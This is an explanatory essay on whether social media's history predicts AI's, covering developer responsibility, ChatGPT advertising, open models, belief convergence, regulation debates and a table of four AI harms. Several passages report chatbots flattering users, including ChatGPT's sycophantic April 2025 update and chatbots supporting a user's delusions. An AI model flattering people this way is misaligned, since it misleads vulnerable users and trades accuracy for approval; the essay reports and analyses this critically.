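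Comparing social media's harms to tobacco's is misleading. Smoking makes a person many times more likely to get lung cancer, whereas people who left Instagram felt only slightly better on average. Tobacco executives' denials that cigarettes cause cancer were false, but Nick Clegg was probably right that social media is not the primary driver of polarization.

The comparison with cigarettes understates how much control platforms have over how harmful their products are. No manufacturer has found a way to make a cigarette safe, so the main remedy is for people to smoke less, whereas Facebook could change its ranking formula and keep its users.

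The comparison with tobacco fits AI developers even less well. Cigarette companies spent decades playing down the danger of their product, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published long accounts of how theirs might cause catastrophes. Those accounts may leave out important risks, but they are not a campaign to persuade the public that AI is harmless.

### Are AI developers in the same position?

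Google DeepMind's decision to leave structural risks out of a research plan is not much like Facebook's public denials. Google DeepMind acknowledged those risks in the plan, whereas Mark Zuckerberg was answering a congressional committee about harms that critics said his company was causing. Leaving a risk out of a plan can still lead to neglect if every team leaves it to another team. A reasonable test is whether someone at the company is responsible for measuring the risk and can delay a release because of it. By that test, OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework matters more, because that document helps to decide which models the company releases. The closest match to the platforms' denials is OpenAI's claim in a court filing that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death.

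Another difference is that Facebook had measured some of the harms it played down, while many structural risks from AI are still forecasts. Nobody has measured a gradual loss of human control over politics, so no developer can be withholding the result. In *Why AI Companies Are Morally More Guilty Than Social Media?*, the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein argues that foresight makes AI developers more culpable. She says Facebook began as careless and became reckless only when it learned of the damage and carried on, whereas AI developers were reckless from the start because they had long worried that humanlike chatbots would make people emotionally dependent and released them anyway.

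Her own definition of recklessness requires knowing that harm is likely, not just possible. But developers can no longer say they are only guessing about emotional reliance, because OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show possible signs of it. For harms that are still only predicted, the platform record mainly supports a duty to measure, since the developer often holds the data that would show whether a prediction is coming true.

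Outsiders may find it harder to check AI companies than social media platforms. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) points out that researchers can collect what a social media algorithm shows, at least from public profiles, whereas only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, also recalls how quickly platforms ended the access they had voluntarily given researchers. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

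AI is easier to study than social media in one respect, because anyone can hold thousands of test conversations with a chatbot, as the persuasion researchers did, whereas nobody outside Facebook could run its ranking formula. Such tests can reveal a tendency to flatter, but they cannot show what the chatbot tells a lonely teenager after six months of daily use.

Brady and Finkel expect AI to repeat the history of social media because of its business model, not its technology. OpenAI put advertisements into the free version of ChatGPT in February 2026, and within six weeks they were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year. OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel argue that a company that depends on attention will gradually design its product to hold attention, even if advertisers never influence an answer.

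This forecast is plausible, but it does not explain the best-documented failure so far. ChatGPT's sycophantic update came in April 2025, nine months before OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements, and training on users' ratings was probably one of the causes. Advertising could make such failures more common or give companies more reason to leave them unfixed, but a subscription business also benefits when customers come back. The sum was also small at that point, about a two-thousandth of Meta's revenue in 2025. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) argues that AI companies, unlike platforms, have an economic incentive to be accurate. This is probably true for customers who use a chatbot for work, but less so for people who want it to take their side in a breakup.

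Open models are another difference between AI and social media. Only Facebook could change Facebook's feed, but if one AI developer refuses a person's request, that person can turn to a model that no developer controls. Sanders and Schneier recommend open models as a remedy for the concentrated power of large companies, but this remedy would also reduce what any one company can prevent. This matters most for deliberate misuse. But most people use a handful of free products from large companies and will never install their own model, so the default behaviour of those products still affects them.

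### The case that chatbots are the opposite of social media

Some critics of the analogy think AI will bring people's beliefs closer together. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews calls the printing press and social media "diverging" because they expose people to more varied accounts of the world and drive their beliefs apart. Matthews calls American network television "converging". In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts, which relied on much the same official sources.

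Matthews puts chatbots among the technologies that make beliefs converge. Their developers train them on very similar collections of text, and until a user supplies some context, a model behaves in much the same way for everyone. His example is a dispute on X over an immigration agent's fatal shooting of a driver in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok whether the driver had been trying to run the agent over, and it answered that she had not. This annoyed many conservatives on the platform, which Elon Musk owns. According to Matthews, competing chatbots gave similar answers. About half of ChatGPT use is asking for information, so he expects many small corrections of this kind to bring people's beliefs closer together.

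Williams, quoted by Matthews, reaches a similar conclusion: "Whereas social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it." (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) There is some evidence for this. Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026) used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how popular chatbots shape political conversations, and found that the chatbots were depolarising. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable". Even if the analysis is right, people who come to agree about facts or policies may still dislike one another.

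Matthews says sycophancy gives him the most pause, because a chatbot that supports one user's delusions is no longer giving everyone the same answer. He suspects this affects a minority of users after very long conversations, and that the prospect of large legal payouts is pushing companies to train their models out of it. Social media companies faced less legal pressure in their early years, because Section 230 blocked most such lawsuits.

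Brady and Finkel answer that the chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories worked because researchers had designed them to challenge users with evidence. A company that maximises engagement would do the opposite. The disagreement is therefore partly about what developers will choose to reward, and both sides assume the choice matters. If Matthews and Williams are right, a few companies can move the beliefs of hundreds of millions of people towards a common view. That would be good news about polarization, but developers would find it harder to say that public opinion is outside their control. As an example of what convergence could mean on television, Matthews recalls that the head of CBS fired a reporter in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of civil rights activists.

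The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, objects to the bolder conclusion about early regulation. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025) calls the comparison a "false equivalency". ITIF argues that the comparison assumes early rules would have made social media better, though people still disagree about what better means. Some want platforms to remove more controversial posts, and others want fewer removed. Even where people share a goal, such as privacy, Congress has failed for years to agree on a law. Rules can also backfire, as when a measure against online sex trafficking put sex workers in danger. ITIF adds that AI in twenty years is as impossible to foresee now as today's platforms were in 2005, and that regulating too early could mean slower economic growth for the United States and the loss of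 its lead over China.

In *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute adds that no lawmaker thirty years ago expected the many small businesses that now depend on the internet. Stricter rules might have kept some of them from ever starting.

These are good reasons to distrust sweeping laws based on an analogy. They do not show that platforms had no way to reduce harm, or that an AI developer's disclaimer should be believed. ITIF also accepts that regulation should address specific harms that the market handles badly, and its later work identifies some. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) calls platforms and chatbots "vastly different" and opposes copying age checks and bans from platforms to chatbots. But Ambrose also writes that recent suicides and shootings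 show a clear need for effective rules on chatbots and children.

### Four AI harms and who can reduce them

The precedent may hold for one AI harm and fail for another. A developer has a lever comparable to feed ranking if it can make a change alone, the change reduces the harm, and other companies' products do not quickly bring the harm back. A simple formula expresses the last condition:

net reduction = h × (1 − d)

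Here h is the harm that the developer removes from its own product, and d is the share that returns through other products. If h is 1,000 cases, the world has 900 fewer cases when d is 0.1, but only 50 fewer when d is 0.95. Nobody has measured d for AI, so the table gives judgements, not estimates.

| Harm | What one developer can change | How much returns through others | Comparable to feed ranking? |
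|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Flattery, humanlike manner, breaks, age limits | Probably little | Yes |
| Mass persuasion | Accuracy, taking sides, reply length | Little in ordinary use, much in deliberate campaigns | Partly |
| Job displacement | Prices, release dates, which tasks to train for | Probably most | No |
| Racing between developers | Its own pace and testing | Unknown | Only for its own releases |

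Emotional reliance is the closest match, because one company controls how the chatbot behaves, and OpenAI reported large improvements within months. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that some users would leave for a more flattering rival, but most people probably would not switch chatbots over a slightly cooler tone.

Having one identifiable owner does not guarantee that anyone will hold that owner to account. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found that only 48 were tagged as having a response. Many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses, while deepfakes by unknown makers prompted the strongest demands for new laws. The database relies on press reports and began tagging responses only in 2023, so the proportions are rough.

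Mass persuasion belongs in the middle because it covers two situations. A developer can stop its chatbot from quietly favouring one side, and this protects the chatbot's users even if open models are available. Propagandists are harder to stop because they can switch to an open model.

With job displacement, employers decide whom to replace. A developer cannot make an insurance company keep its claims clerks by changing how it trains a model, and if it refused to sell the company a suitable model, another developer would probably sell it one. A developer that trains models to do office work still contributes to the job losses, and it may owe something even if it cannot prevent them. Sanders and Schneier suggest a remedy that would not depend on developers being able to prevent the losses. States would tax AI companies, as Maryland taxes digital advertising, and spend the money on job training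 and other public services.

Racing is the most structural of the four, because the harm comes from how developers respond to one another. If one developer slows down, its rivals may feel less pressure to hurry, or they may take its customers. But each developer still decides how long to test its own model, just as Uber's engineers controlled the emergency brake that competitive pressure had led them to switch off. Bernstein sees the same pressure when developers give general chatbots human qualities to compete with companion apps. A developer that blames the race for a hasty release has a good argument for rules that also bind its rivals, and would find it hard to justify lobbying against them.
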